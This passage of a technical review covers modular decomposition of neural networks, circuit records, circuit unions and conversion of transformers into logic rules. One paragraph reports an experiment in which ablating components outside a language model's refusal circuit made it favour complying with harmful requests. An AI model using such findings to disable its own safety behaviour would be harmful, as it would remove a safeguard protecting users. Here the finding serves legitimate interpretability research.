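To test reuse, Pan and Rajan built two-class classifiers from pairs of modules and compared them with networks trained from scratch on the same two classes. When both modules came from the same network, the classifiers built from modules scored 2.5 points higher on average. However, the comparison networks were weak. One was only 81.2% accurate on its two CIFAR-10 classes, although the original network was 86.7% accurate on all ten.

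Pairs with one module from CIFAR-10 and one from CIFAR-100 did much worse, averaging 84.7% compared with 97.4% for the trained networks. A module learns to reject only the classes in its own dataset. Pan and Rajan therefore showed each module examples of its partner's class and adjusted which units it kept, raising the average to 89.8%. But this makes the module less independent, because someone has to adjust it again for each new partner.

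Replacing modules from a weaker network with modules for the same classes from a stronger one improved the recombined classifier by 0.7 points on average. The CIFAR-10 classifier's score rose from 78.6% to between 79.2% and 80.9%, depending on the module, but remained below the 85.3% that the weaker network scored before it was cut into modules.

Pan and Rajan's motivating example is Google Photos, which once labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google removed the label, but Pan and Rajan suggest replacing the faulty module instead. They built a 202-class classifier and replaced its gorilla module with one from a network that had trained for longer, and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 27.2%. This accuracy is over all classes, so it does not show whether the classifier confused people with gorillas less often.

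Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement*, extended the method to recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step. Most of these networks use activation functions whose output is rarely exactly zero, so looking for inactive units does not work. Instead, they compare how strongly each unit responds, on average, to examples of the class and to other examples, and remove units that respond less strongly to the class. They stop after removing 20%, because removing more damaged the modules.

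One study tested 60 networks on five text datasets, with tasks such as tagging each word with its part of speech. Using the same units at every step lowered scores by 25.8 points on average, and by 50.9 points in networks that give an output at each step. Choosing the units separately for each step reduced the average drop to 0.74 points. The module for verbs is then a series of modules, one for each position in the sentence. Each has its own copy of the weights, so together they may take up more space than the original network.

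Reusing two modules from the same type of recurrent network lowered scores by 0.58 points on average compared with training from scratch. Mixing network types lowered scores by 3.3 to 6.2 points for reuse and 4.6 to 9.8 points for replacement.

### Learning which weights to keep

In *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021) train a mask for each class instead of recording activity. They freeze the network's weights and give each weight a score. The mask keeps the weights with the highest scores, such as the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. Training changes only the scores and a small added layer, which turns the network's outputs into a yes or no for one class. The resulting modules can be combined without further training.

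Kingetsu and colleagues want their modules to overlap so that a classifier combining them needs fewer weights. If two modules each keep 10% of the weights and share none, a classifier that uses both needs 20%. To increase the overlap, they add a training term that pulls each module's scores towards the average across all modules. In a small network for handwritten digits, this reduced the weights needed for two modules from 17.5% to 12.2% of the network. Kingetsu and colleagues therefore want a high Jaccard index between modules, while Pan and Rajan want a low index between each module and the whole network.

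With masks of 10%, the recombined classifiers scored 95.9 to 96.8% on MNIST and 84.6 to 86.4% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. Kingetsu and colleagues compare these scores with those of three variants of the first version of the activity-based method, which Pan and Rajan published in 2020 for small fully connected networks. Most of the variants' scores were 94.9 to 96.8% on MNIST and 85.8 to 88.0% on Fashion-MNIST, but one variant fell to 69.2% and 77.6% on one network design. Learned masks beat all three variants in only two of eight comparisons, both on MNIST.

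### Training networks to be modular

In *Modularizing while Training*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary networks are hard to split into modules because they aren't trained for it. They report that modules from the 2020 method keep 76% of the weights. CNNSplitter, a later tool that searches a trained network for the filters each class needs, keeps 57% of the filters.

Their own method, MwT, adds small layers that decide which filters to use for each image. It then measures two properties that software engineers want from modules. Cohesion is the average Jaccard index between the sets of filters used for different images of the same class, and coupling is the index between the modules of two classes. If the cat module consists of filters 1, 2 and 3 and the dog module of filters 3 and 4, they share one filter out of four and their coupling is 0.25. Training minimises

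L = L_class + α·L_cohesion + β·L_coupling,

where L_class is the usual classification loss, and the other two terms penalise low cohesion and high coupling. Sets of filters change in jumps, which gradient descent can't handle, so these terms use a smooth measure of similarity instead.

With MwT, two standard networks lost an average of 1.05 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, and their modules kept 20.5% of the filters. On the networks used to test CNNSplitter, MwT lost 1.1 points and kept 14.6% of the filters, while CNNSplitter lost 2.9 points and kept 56.8%. Reusing the modules requires a new output layer and about five more rounds of training. The resulting classifiers were 0.8 points less accurate than the full networks, though the retraining partly explains why the gap was so small.

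*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for added layers and retraining. Its method, MODA, adds three terms to the training loss. One makes activations more similar for images of the same class, another makes them less similar between classes, and the third reduces the number of active units. A module then consists of the units active on at least 90% of the images of its class. Across 15 combinations of network and dataset, average accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 83.9% for ordinary training.

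Ngo and colleagues also retested MwT, along with GradSplitter and INCITE, two tools that cut up networks after training. The table gives the average accuracy of classifiers built without retraining from different selections of modules. All the modules come from VGG16, a widely used image network.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Share of weights in a CIFAR-10 module |
|---|---|---|---|
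| Full network, ordinary training | 95.2% | 78.2% | – |
| MODA | 94.5% | 78.2% | 2.7% |
| GradSplitter | 94.7% | 47.3% | 58.7% |
| INCITE | 73.8% | 39.0% | 52.0% |
| MwT | 47.9% | 6.8% | 52.2% |

These figures understate what MwT can do in practice because it includes retraining, but they show that its modules do not work when combined without it. The modules are also larger here than in Qi and colleagues' results because Ngo and colleagues count every weight, including those in fully connected layers, which MwT does not divide.

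All of this work concerns image classifiers and recurrent networks. Ngo and colleagues leave transformers to future work, and attempts to combine parts of language models have used circuits instead.

### What the contract covers

Each module takes the same raw input as the original network and returns a class score, so its contract covers the classifier's input and output but no activations in between. The first condition is that the input has the right format. Pan and Rajan could not combine modules from CIFAR and ImageNet because the images differ in size, and they leave an interface for differing inputs to future work. Imtiaz and colleagues could not combine modules that read a single item with modules that read a sequence.

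The input must also belong to one of the classes the module learned to tell apart, though nobody wrote this condition down. The drop from 97.4% to 84.7% in Pan and Rajan's mixed pairs shows what can happen when this condition fails.

The postcondition is also incomplete, because the scores have no common unit. Suppose that for a picture of a cat, the cat module returns 4 and the dog module returns 3, so the classifier answers "cat". If the dog module came from a network whose scores were all twice as large, it would return 6 and the classifier would answer "dog". A type check would not catch this error, just as it would not catch the bank deposit in euros instead of cents.

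Ngo and colleagues ran into this problem when they replaced one class score in a weak network with the score of a module from a stronger one. Inserting the new score unchanged, as CNNSplitter does, improved accuracy on that class in only 16 of 40 cases. They then added a calibration layer that adjusts all the scores together and trained it on the weak network's data, which raised the count to 38 of 40. The paper's headline average gain of 12 points is for CIFAR-10 alone. Averaging the figures for house numbers gives only 3 points.

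The calibration layer is an adapter, and each combination of networks needs a newly trained one, so modules that rely on it are not substitutable in the software engineer's sense. The layer also makes the gains harder to interpret. In networks whose training had stopped too early, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 classes that were not replaced rose by 6.8 points on average. Ngo and colleagues attribute this to images that the weak network no longer mistakes for the replaced class. But the calibration layer also gives the weak network extra training, and the comparison with CNNSplitter doesn't separate the two effects.

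In these replacements, the weak network and the new module process the image separately, and only their scores are combined. MODA merges modules from the same network layer by layer, but their units already worked together and use the same coordinates. The experiments therefore avoid the problem of making one network's activations usable by another.

### Separate functions or pruned copies?

One objection is that these modules are not separate functions at all, but copies of the whole network with some unneeded units removed. High accuracy after recombination does not answer it. Suppose a network gives scores s_1 to s_n, with total S, and we make a module for each class without removing any units. The "not" output of module i is then the average of the other scores, so the module's lead for its own class is

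s_i − (S − s_i)/(n − 1) = (n·s_i − S)/(n − 1).

Since n and S are the same for every module, the module with the largest lead has the highest s_i, and its class is the one the original network would choose. Ten complete copies of a ten-class network would therefore recombine with no loss of accuracy, so accuracy measures the damage done by pruning rather than how separate the modules are.

Kingetsu and colleagues tested each digit module on recognising every digit, using images of which half showed that digit and half showed the others. The modules scored over 90% on their own digit and about 44 to 47% on the rest. They took this to mean that each module can classify only its own class. But a perfect detector of 3s would get the same result. If the task is to recognise 7s, it wrongly outputs "no" for every 7, which is half the images. In the other half, it is wrong only about the 3s, which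 are one in nine, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 8/9 = 44.4%. A complete copy of the network with a yes-or-no output for 3s would score the same, so the test can't be used to determine what is inside the module.

The overlap figures are more informative, and they support the objection for most methods that prune finished networks by activity. Pan and Rajan's modules overlap with the whole network by 0.63 on average. Imtiaz and colleagues describe their modules as significantly different from the original network, but the overlap is 0.82 to 0.83, about what we would expect from a method that stops after removing 20% of the units.

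Modular training produces much smaller modules, and they differ from each other. In Qi and colleagues' main experiments, each module kept 20.5% of the filters on average, but all ten together used 83%, whereas ten identical modules would use no more filters than one.

MODA's results depend heavily on the network and dataset. The table gives the average module size and the average overlap between two modules, both as shares of the full network's weights. Dividing the overlap by the module size gives the share of a module's weights that it has in common with another module.

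| Network and dataset | Module size | Overlap between two modules | Share of a module in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 52% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 8.9% | 4.4% | 49% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 68% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 22.7% | 14.6% | 64% |
| VGG16, 100 dog breeds from ImageNet | 7.9% | 7.4% | 94% |
| MobileNet, 100 dog breeds from ImageNet | 72.7% | 70.9% | 98% |
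| ResNet18, 100 random ImageNet classes | 98.2% | 97.4% | 99% |

In VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, two modules share more than 99% of the weights in each of the first three convolutional layers, but less than 0.15% in the last three, so the objection holds only for the early layers. Modules can reasonably share layers, just as two functions in a program can use the same library. But a library has its own interface, and nobody has specified one for these early layers.

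On ImageNet, the ResNet18 and MobileNet modules are nearly copies of the whole network. One possible reason is that MODA counts a filter as active if it responds anywhere in the image, which is more likely in a larger image.

The VGG16 modules for dog breeds contain only 7.9% of the model's weights, but each could include most of the convolutional layers. From Ngo and colleagues' figures, those layers hold about 15 million of the 135 million weights in the ImageNet model, or 11%, and the rest are in the fully connected layers. The modules also overlap, with 94% of one breed's module the same as in another's.

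## Experiments that name, store and combine circuits

Researchers can name a class module after the labelled class it detects. A circuit in a transformer has no such label, so they identify it by listing its parts, such as head 6 in layer 9 or feature 12314. Anyone who wants to reuse the circuit, replace it or combine it with another then depends on that list.

### Numbers as names

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads along with their weights changes their numbers but not what the network computes. If a developer retrains the network from a different random start, the same mechanism may end up in another head, so a head number can't reliably identify a mechanism across training runs.

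Feature numbers can change even if nobody retrains the network. They usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from the list. Each position in the list is called a latent, and researchers treat latents as candidate features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

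The order of the latents is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the weights that detect each latent and once with the weights that reconstruct the activation from it. A latent counts as shared if it is matched with the same latent in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

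By this measure, two autoencoders for Pythia-160M with about 32,000 latents each shared 42% of their latents, and two for Llama 3 8B with 131,000 each shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight, so renumbering can't match them.

Some of these unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words. A contract that mentions the first latent would have no equivalent in the second autoencoder, although both autoencoders describe the same network.

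The instability depends on the autoencoder. Longer training increased the overlap and more latents reduced it. An older design, which penalises large latent values, was more stable than the newer one, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents. Earlier studies of small autoencoders of the older kind found that over 90% of latents matched. Shared starting weights can also inflate the agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in one public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models started from the same random seed. They suspect that another team's success in matching features across layers depended on this.

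### When the numbering creates the agreement

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a similar problem with attention heads. They trained two transformers, each with 1,024 heads, to predict the next step of short logical proofs. One was ordinary, and the other had 75% of its weights fixed at zero during training. For each task, they ranked the heads by how many of the circuit's connections passed through them, then compared the two models' top ten heads.

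On problems that both models solved, the average Jaccard index was 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the program broke ties by head number. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head out of ten. The circuits and scores had not changed, so nearly all the agreement had come from breaking ties by head number.

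They also ranked the heads by how much ablating each one changed the model's loss. The index was then 0.00585, which is what we get if the two models share one head in one of the nine tasks and none in the other eight. Two random sets of ten heads would score 0.00534.

These low scores don't prove that the models use different mechanisms, since two networks with identical mechanisms could also score zero if their heads are in a different order. A comparison that ignores head numbers and groups connections by layer and type gave 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected by chance. But in one example that Sheng and Fu examined in detail, both models carried out the same process with different components. An attention head selected an earlier position and copied information from it, and later MLPs raised the score of the right proof step. A name that describes this role could apply to both models,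 much as Bagheri's role-based names for packet locations worked across different depths.

### A typed record of a circuit

Circuit-search programs usually store their results in incompatible formats. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that addresses this by having 13 search algorithms return the same type of record.

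| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | the two-name task |
| Model | GPT-2 Small |
| Search algorithm | EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of patching from gradients |
| Granularity | whole heads and MLPs, or single neurons |
| Scores | one importance score per component |
| Search settings | number of examples, share of components to leave out |

A pruning tool can read this record whichever algorithm produced it. The record is a software interface between the programs that study the network, not between parts of the network. No field describes the activations that the circuit accepts or returns. If the one-bit producers A, B and C each had a consumer trained to read their packets, all three would get the same importance score, even though none could replace another.

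The preconditions that the library checks apply to prompts. Many of its algorithms compare a clean prompt with a corrupt one position by position, so both must have the same number of tokens. In one experiment, CircuitKIT dropped 69 of 334 pairs because their lengths differed. It can also grade a dataset green, yellow or red before a search, partly by checking whether the model gets the answers right often enough.

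Some fact-editing tools need a matrix that records how the inputs to an MLP's weights vary together. The library estimates this matrix separately for each model and layer, using text that the user supplies, and stores it outside the circuit record. The matrix is the closest thing to a description of valid activations, but it only describes which inputs are common, not which ones the layer handles correctly.

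One of Seth and colleagues' own experiments shows why the omission matters. They searched Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for the circuit that makes it refuse harmful requests, and kept 256 of 364 components. With the other components patched towards their activations on harmless requests, the circuit preserved 85% of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests. With the other components set to zero, the model favoured complying with harmful requests, even more than with harmless ones. The circuit therefore has a precondition on the activations it receives from the rest of the network, which the record doesn't state. The result comes from a single run.

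The record needs to include the algorithm because different algorithms return different circuits. On the two-name task, Seth and colleagues compared the 15 top-ranked components from each of six algorithms with the 15 heads that researchers had earlier identified by hand. Three gradient-based methods found nine or ten of these heads, while another method, CD-T, found none. CD-T's circuit still scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour.

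This contrast is less stark than it looks, because the overlap covers only the top 15 components, and the circuits tested for faithfulness may be much larger. The same setting kept 70% of the components in a Llama model. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that a task can have several faithful circuits with different structures, and finds them by penalising overlap during the search. "The circuit for the two-name task in GPT-2" is therefore not a unique name. Anani and colleagues' certificates don't solve this, because they protect one algorithm's result against changes in the dataset, not against a change of algorithm.

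A common format also doesn't guarantee that records will work equally well. Seth and colleagues removed 30% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using different records to choose what to remove, and tested it on yes-or-no questions. The model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy with one algorithm's record and 57.1% with EAP-IG's, compared with 51.9% when they removed parts at random. Across ten ways of choosing, those with higher faithfulness in patching tests tended to do worse (a rank correlation of −0.78). These results come from one model and one dataset.

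### Combining circuits by their masks

Researchers can also store a circuit as a mask that marks which parts to keep and which to ablate. The simplest way to combine two circuits is to take the union of their masks, which keeps every part that either circuit keeps.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this on a transformer with 58 million parameters that they had trained to edit strings. They learned a mask for each operation over the individual numbers that the attention layers and MLPs output, and replaced the numbers outside the mask with their averages. For the input A B C D, six of the ten operations give:

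| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

Some unions could perform an operation that neither circuit could perform alone, but they often became worse at the old ones.

| Circuits combined | Tested on | First alone | Second alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat, reverse | echo | fails | fails | 78% |
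| swap, reverse | shift | fails | fails | 33% |
| repeat, reverse | copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| swap, reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |

Running repeat and then reverse on A B C D gives D C B A D C B A, whereas echo gives A B C D D, so the union of the two circuits is not composition in the programmer's sense. In hindsight, echo looks like a copy of the string followed by the first letter of its reversal, but nobody could have predicted the 78% from a description of the two circuits. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the union shifts the activations towards a region where the network can do one of its other operations.

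The full network already performs echo with over 95% accuracy. A union of circuits turns more of that network back on, and a union of enough circuits would restore all of it. The union may therefore be recovering an ability that the masks had switched off.

The order in which two circuits are combined also matters, even though the union of their masks is the same either way. Parts outside both masks need some constant value, and Mondorf and colleagues use each part's average on the first circuit's task. Combining repeat with reverse therefore uses different constants from combining reverse with repeat. A mask without these constants is an incomplete description of a circuit, as was CircuitKIT's record of the refusal circuit.

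### Merging 39 speech circuits

Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *CircuitTree*, combined far more circuits. In HuBERT, a speech model, they found one circuit for each of 15 English vowels and 24 consonants. Each circuit detects whether its sound occurs in a recorded syllable. The search method, from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), learns two masks, one for the model's weights and one for the edges between its components. To choose between sounds, the system picks the one whose score exceeds its own threshold by the most.

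Plain unions of two vowel circuits did much worse than the same two circuits run separately. Wei and colleagues give two reasons.

**Density domination** occurs when one circuit keeps many more weights than the other. Some of their circuits kept 2 to 3% of the weights and others 15 to 20%, so the union behaved much like the denser one. They correct for this by scaling the masks, one weight matrix at a time. If circuit i keeps a share d_i of a matrix, its scale factor is

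σ_i = t / d_i,

where t is the geometric mean of the shares. With shares of 2% and 18%, t is √(0.02 × 0.18) = 6%, so the sparse circuit gets a factor of 3 and the dense one a factor of 1/3. The method limits the factors to between 0.05 and 5.

**Interference** occurs when a part that one circuit needs harms the other. Suppose circuit A needs a unit to be positive and keeps an edge that adds 2 to it. Circuit B keeps an edge that adds −3 to the same unit. In the union, the unit receives −1 and A fails, even though everything A kept is still there. Adding an extra node to a valid circuit breaks Hadad and colleagues' XOR contract in the same way.

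Scaling doesn't prevent interference, so Wei and colleagues merge only the parts that the circuits can tolerate sharing. They divide the masks into 193 pieces, such as the mask for one weight matrix or the list of edges into one component. The algorithm then works through the network from input to output:

1. Replace the circuits' separate masks for one piece with their union.
2. Test every circuit in the group again.
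3. Keep the union if each circuit's F1 score, which counts both missed sounds and false alarms, stays within 0.02 of its score before merging. Otherwise, restore the separate masks.

Adding circuits to a growing group one at a time is slow, because every new member requires testing all the others again. With 15 vowels, this takes 119 tests per piece. Merging pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on takes 59. A data structure called the CircuitTree records which pieces are shared at each merge. If two vowels can share a piece but a larger group can't, the pair still shares it.

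| Vowel recogniser | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full HuBERT model | 86.4% |
| Separate circuits | 82.3% |
| Merged one at a time | 77.9% |
| Merged in pairs | 81.8% |
| Merged with the most similar first | 82.2% |

To transcribe whole syllables, the system uses another circuit to determine whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The vowel and consonant trees then each identify a sound, and the system puts the two sounds in that order. All three results must be right, which helps explain why accuracy is lower than for vowels alone. The merged circuits transcribed 64.8% of syllables correctly, and the separate circuits 66.0%. Wei and colleagues give no error bars for this difference and do not specify which recordings they used for the tests during merging.

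As the paper says, no single circuit can transcribe syllables, but the separate circuits can do it together once someone adds a step that puts the sounds in order. The merging algorithm is designed to preserve the circuits' existing abilities while sharing parts between them, and it does this well.

In the headline sharing figure of 99.5%, a piece counts as shared if at least some of the sounds use the same mask for it. Only 30.3% of the pieces are shared by all the sounds. The rest still need different masks for different sounds, so the result is not a single small network that recognises 39 sounds. Merging also barely changed the share of the model that the vowel circuits keep, which went from 1.13% to 1.10%.

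### Unions within a single network

Sheng and Fu ran a useful control for this kind of experiment. Some of their proof tasks combine simpler ones. For example, proving "(p and q) or r" takes one step for "and" and another for "or". For each combined task, they kept only the union of the circuits for its simpler tasks and measured how many of the model's correct predictions survived. They then repeated the test with circuits for the wrong simple tasks, and with random parts of the same size from the same layers.

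| Parts kept | Ordinary model | Model with 75% of weights at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits for the right simple tasks | 92.6% | 92.0% |
| Circuits for the wrong simple tasks | 77.4% | 72.2% |
| Random parts | 29.8% | 33.2% |

The right circuits do best, so the union preserves something specific to the task. But the wrong circuits provide two thirds to three quarters of the improvement over random parts, perhaps because all the tasks use the same proof format. A union that works is therefore weak evidence that its circuits are the building blocks of the larger task, unless the wrong circuits fail the same test.

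Some combined tasks also need parts that belong to none of the simple circuits. In the model with 75% of its weights at zero, ablating these parts reduced the share of fully correct steps on "(p or q) or r" from 97.5% to 29.5%, while the simple tasks stayed at 100%. The share fell only from 100% to 93% on "(p and q) or r", and in some other models ablating the extra parts had no effect. Where these parts matter, they may connect the simple steps, and a union of the simple circuits would lack that connection.

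None of these experiments tests whether a circuit can work with a new producer or consumer. All the circuits in a union come from one network, whose parts were trained together to use each other's activations. A mask leaves those connections unchanged, so the only new problem is the extra activity from the other circuit. A reusable circuit must work despite that activity, and the speech circuits show that this can't be assumed even within one model.

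Suppose we rotate the residual stream in a copy of the network, as Elhage and colleagues describe. Every circuit still works, and CircuitKIT could give both versions the same scores. But if we combine circuit A's weights from the original with circuit B's from the copy, the circuits write to the stream in different coordinates, and a component that reads from both will generally get the wrong values. The mask records which parts to keep, but not the coordinate system that the union also relies on.

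In the syllable transcriber, the first circuit determines the order of the sounds, and therefore how the system uses the other circuits. It returns one of two labels, "consonant first" or "vowel first", which ordinary code reads. The rest of the system would work with any circuit that returned the same labels, including one from a different network.

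## Replacing learned signals with discrete symbols

If only a finite set of symbols could cross an interface inside a network, the interface could be as exact as the two labels in the syllable transcriber. A program could check a packet by looking it up in a list. A packet could not be slightly wrong, since it would be either the right symbol or a different one. The contract would still have to state what each symbol means.

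Li and colleagues proved that the total error of such stages is at most the sum of their individual errors. They convert an ordinary network into logic after training, while other researchers build networks that use symbols, or have very few connections, from the start.

### Predicates and truth tables

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained language models, DistilGPT2 (6 blocks, 82 million parameters) and BERT-base (12 blocks, 109 million), to sort tweets into four emotions, then converted each model into a logic circuit. In the circuit, each token carries a state from a finite list instead of a vector. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about these states, such as "this token is in state 5" or "head 3 selects a token in state 5". Each block determines which predicates hold for a token and uses rules to choose its next state. At the last block, the predicates that hold for one token,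 the readout token, add votes for each emotion, and the circuit outputs the emotion with the most votes.

Li and colleagues derive the rules from truth tables that record which combinations of predicates occur in the training tweets and what should follow each one. Combinations that never occur are "don't-cares", for which the rule may return anything. The method then searches for the shortest expression in AND, OR and NOT that fits the recorded rows. To give an invented example, a rule might decide whether a token moves to a state associated with sadness.

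| Crying emoji selected | "lol" selected | Training tweets | Rule 1: crying emoji | Rule 2: crying emoji and not "lol" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | not sad | not sad | not sad |
| no | yes | not sad | not sad | not sad |
| yes | no | sad | sad | sad |
| yes | yes | never occurs | sad | not sad |

Both rules fit the training tweets, and the method picks rule 1 because it is shorter. A tweet with both "lol" and a crying emoji would then count as sad, although nothing in the data supports this. The don't-cares therefore leave a precondition unstated, just as Gopinath and colleagues' minimal patterns omitted "b2 off" because the existing producer never violated it. A new producer could send only valid symbols but combine them in ways whose answer nobody chose.

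Li and colleagues find the exact shortest expression for tables of a few hundred entries. The rules for a token's next state depend on many more predicates and have noisy training targets, so the method allows some disagreement with the recorded rows and keeps only conditions that the data support.

### Interfaces defined by use

Replacing a signal with discrete symbols also requires choosing the set of states. Li and colleagues work backwards from the output, where the states only have to separate the four emotions. At each lower interface, they look for states that predict the states above, and merge any two that have almost the same effect on the circuit above. In the DistilGPT2 circuit, one state contained "cry", "miss", "dep" (as in "depression") and "xiety" (as in "anxiety").

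This is close to Parnas's information hiding, because the interface carries little that its consumer doesn't use. Defining an interface by what its consumer uses makes the producer easier to replace, but a new consumer will work only if it needs no distinctions beyond those the old one needed. For example, a circuit that had to distinguish missing someone from crying could not use this interface, because the state no longer contains that difference.

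### Attention as short tables

An attention head normally multiplies a query vector from one token by a key vector from another. Earlier methods could store the results of multiplying by a fixed weight in a table, but the query and key both change with the input. Li and colleagues reduce each vector to a code of a few bits, so a table of a few hundred entries can hold a whole-number score for every pair of codes. The total score also depends on the key token's position.

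They tried two ways of choosing which tokens a head selects:

- **Order selection** keeps every token whose score is close to the best one. With scores of 7, 3 and 6 and a margin of 1, the head selects the first and third tokens.
- **Rule selection** decides on each token separately from its codes and position, without comparing scores.

Either way, later rules can only test which tokens a head selected and count them. An ordinary head also gives each token a weight, and the conversion discards these weights.

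### Replacement from the output down

Li and colleagues start by replacing the last block with logic. They freeze the logic, train the remaining ordinary blocks to work with it, then repeat the process with the block before it, and so on. This order means they always know which inputs a block uses before they convert the block that produces them. They use only the training tweets that the original network classified correctly (3,032 of 3,257 for DistilGPT2 and 2,695 for BERT), so that the circuit doesn't learn the network's mistakes.

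The retraining protects accuracy, but it also changes the network that the circuit is supposed to describe. With one to three blocks converted, DistilGPT2 scored 75.2 to 75.7%, slightly above the original's 74.7%, but it agreed with the original on only 82 to 91% of test tweets. Several rounds of training alter the first block before it is converted, so the resulting rules may not describe the original first block.

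### Accuracy on tweets

The table gives accuracy on the 1,421 test tweets. The figures for the circuits are averages over three conversions. The bag of word pieces is a classifier that gives each word piece a weight for each emotion and adds up the weights, ignoring word order.

| Classifier | DistilGPT2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, rounded to 8 bits | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| Logic circuit, order selection | 66.5% | 70.0% |
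| Logic circuit, rule selection | 57.4% | 63.7% |
| Bag of word pieces | 64.0% | 64.0% |

The better DistilGPT2 circuit beats the bag of word pieces by 2.5 points, or about 36 tweets. The original network beats it by 10.7 points, so the conversion lost more than three quarters of that advantage. The BERT circuit kept more of its network's advantage, 6.0 of 13.8 points.

Even the 2.5 points are uncertain, because the score varied between conversions with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and a test set of this size adds a standard error of about the same amount. In a single run that used all the training tweets instead of only those the network got right, the DistilGPT2 circuit scored 63.9%, no better than counting words. Li and colleagues also don't report a natural baseline, a bag of word pieces trained on all the tweets with their correct labels. Rule selection, the only version in which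 every step before the final vote is a rule, did not beat the simple baseline for either model.

The circuits capture something about the networks that word counts do not. On 2,000 tweets from other tasks, the DistilGPT2 circuit gave the same answer as the network 62.1% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the bag of word pieces. For BERT, the figures were 59.1% and 46.3%. But even on the emotion task, the two circuits matched their networks' answers on only about 70% of test tweets, so neither could replace its network under a contract that required the same answers. Measuring each block's contract error would show where the losses arise, but Li and colleagues report only the accuracy of the whole system after each replacement.

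### One tweet through the rules

Li and colleagues trace how the DistilGPT2 circuit classifies "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a loudly crying face. The correct label is sadness. The tokenizer splits the emoji into two tokens, and a rule in the second-to-last block moves the last of these to a state that we can call A. The rule has five conditions on the tokens that the heads select:

| Condition | What satisfies it in this tweet |
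|---|---|
| Head 8 selects a token in state C | "cry" |
| Head 11 selects a token in state C | "cry" |
| Head 10 selects a token in state D | the emoji itself |
| Some head selects a token with code X | "exhausted" |
| Head 4 selects no token in state E | no such token selected |

In the last block, head 0 of the readout token selects the emoji token. The predicate "head 0 selects a token in state A" then adds 127 votes for sadness and subtracts 57 from joy. A second predicate adds 94 votes for sadness and subtracts 53 from joy, and a third adds 82 for sadness and subtracts 58 from joy.

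Every step can be checked by hand, which is an advantage over reading weights. But 73 predicates hold for this tweet, and the three strongest account for only about a quarter (471) of sadness's 1,909-vote lead over joy. The trace covers only two of the six blocks, and earlier rules put "cry" in state C. "Exhausted" and "cry" suggest sadness on their own, so the example doesn't show that the circuit needed the relations between the words.

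Reading the whole circuit would take a long time. Its logic contains about 240,000 literals (each a predicate or its negation). A separate table, which gives each word piece its first state and codes at each position, takes up 99% of the circuit's storage.

### Programs learned from data

A network designed for symbols needs no such conversion. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles human-written programs into transformer weights. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) trains a transformer under constraints that ensure it can be converted into an equivalent Python program.

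"Learning Transformer Programs" describes a transformer whose residual stream is a list of named variables, each with a limited number of values. Every attention head reads fixed variables, selects a single token and writes its result to a new variable, so components never overwrite each other's output or mix it with their own. Each MLP is a lookup table. During training, the network keeps a probability for each possible choice of variable or rule, and these probabilities gradually concentrate on one option.

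In one program that checks whether brackets match, the first head copies the previous token. An MLP then reads the current and previous tokens and returns 13 if a closing bracket follows an opening bracket of the wrong type, and a later head looks for a 13. The number is arbitrary, but anyone can write the MLP's full contract and check it on all 256 possible inputs, which is impossible for an ordinary MLP.

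The programs scored above 99% on five of seven small tasks, such as sorting strings of up to eight symbols. With longer strings and larger vocabularies, they scored far below ordinary transformers, by over 50 points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues traced part of the problem to training. For reversing strings of up to 16 symbols, the design could express a solution that training rarely found. Three runs reached only 23 to 24%, but when the researchers set the attention patterns and the choice of variables by hand, the network learned the rest and reached 81 to 99.9%.

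The programs can also be hard to read. The one for reversing strings of eight symbols has 1,893 lines, or 713 after automatic pruning, although two layers with one attention head each would be enough to do this. On three of four text classification datasets, the programs did about as well as small ordinary transformers, but neither did much better than a bag of words.

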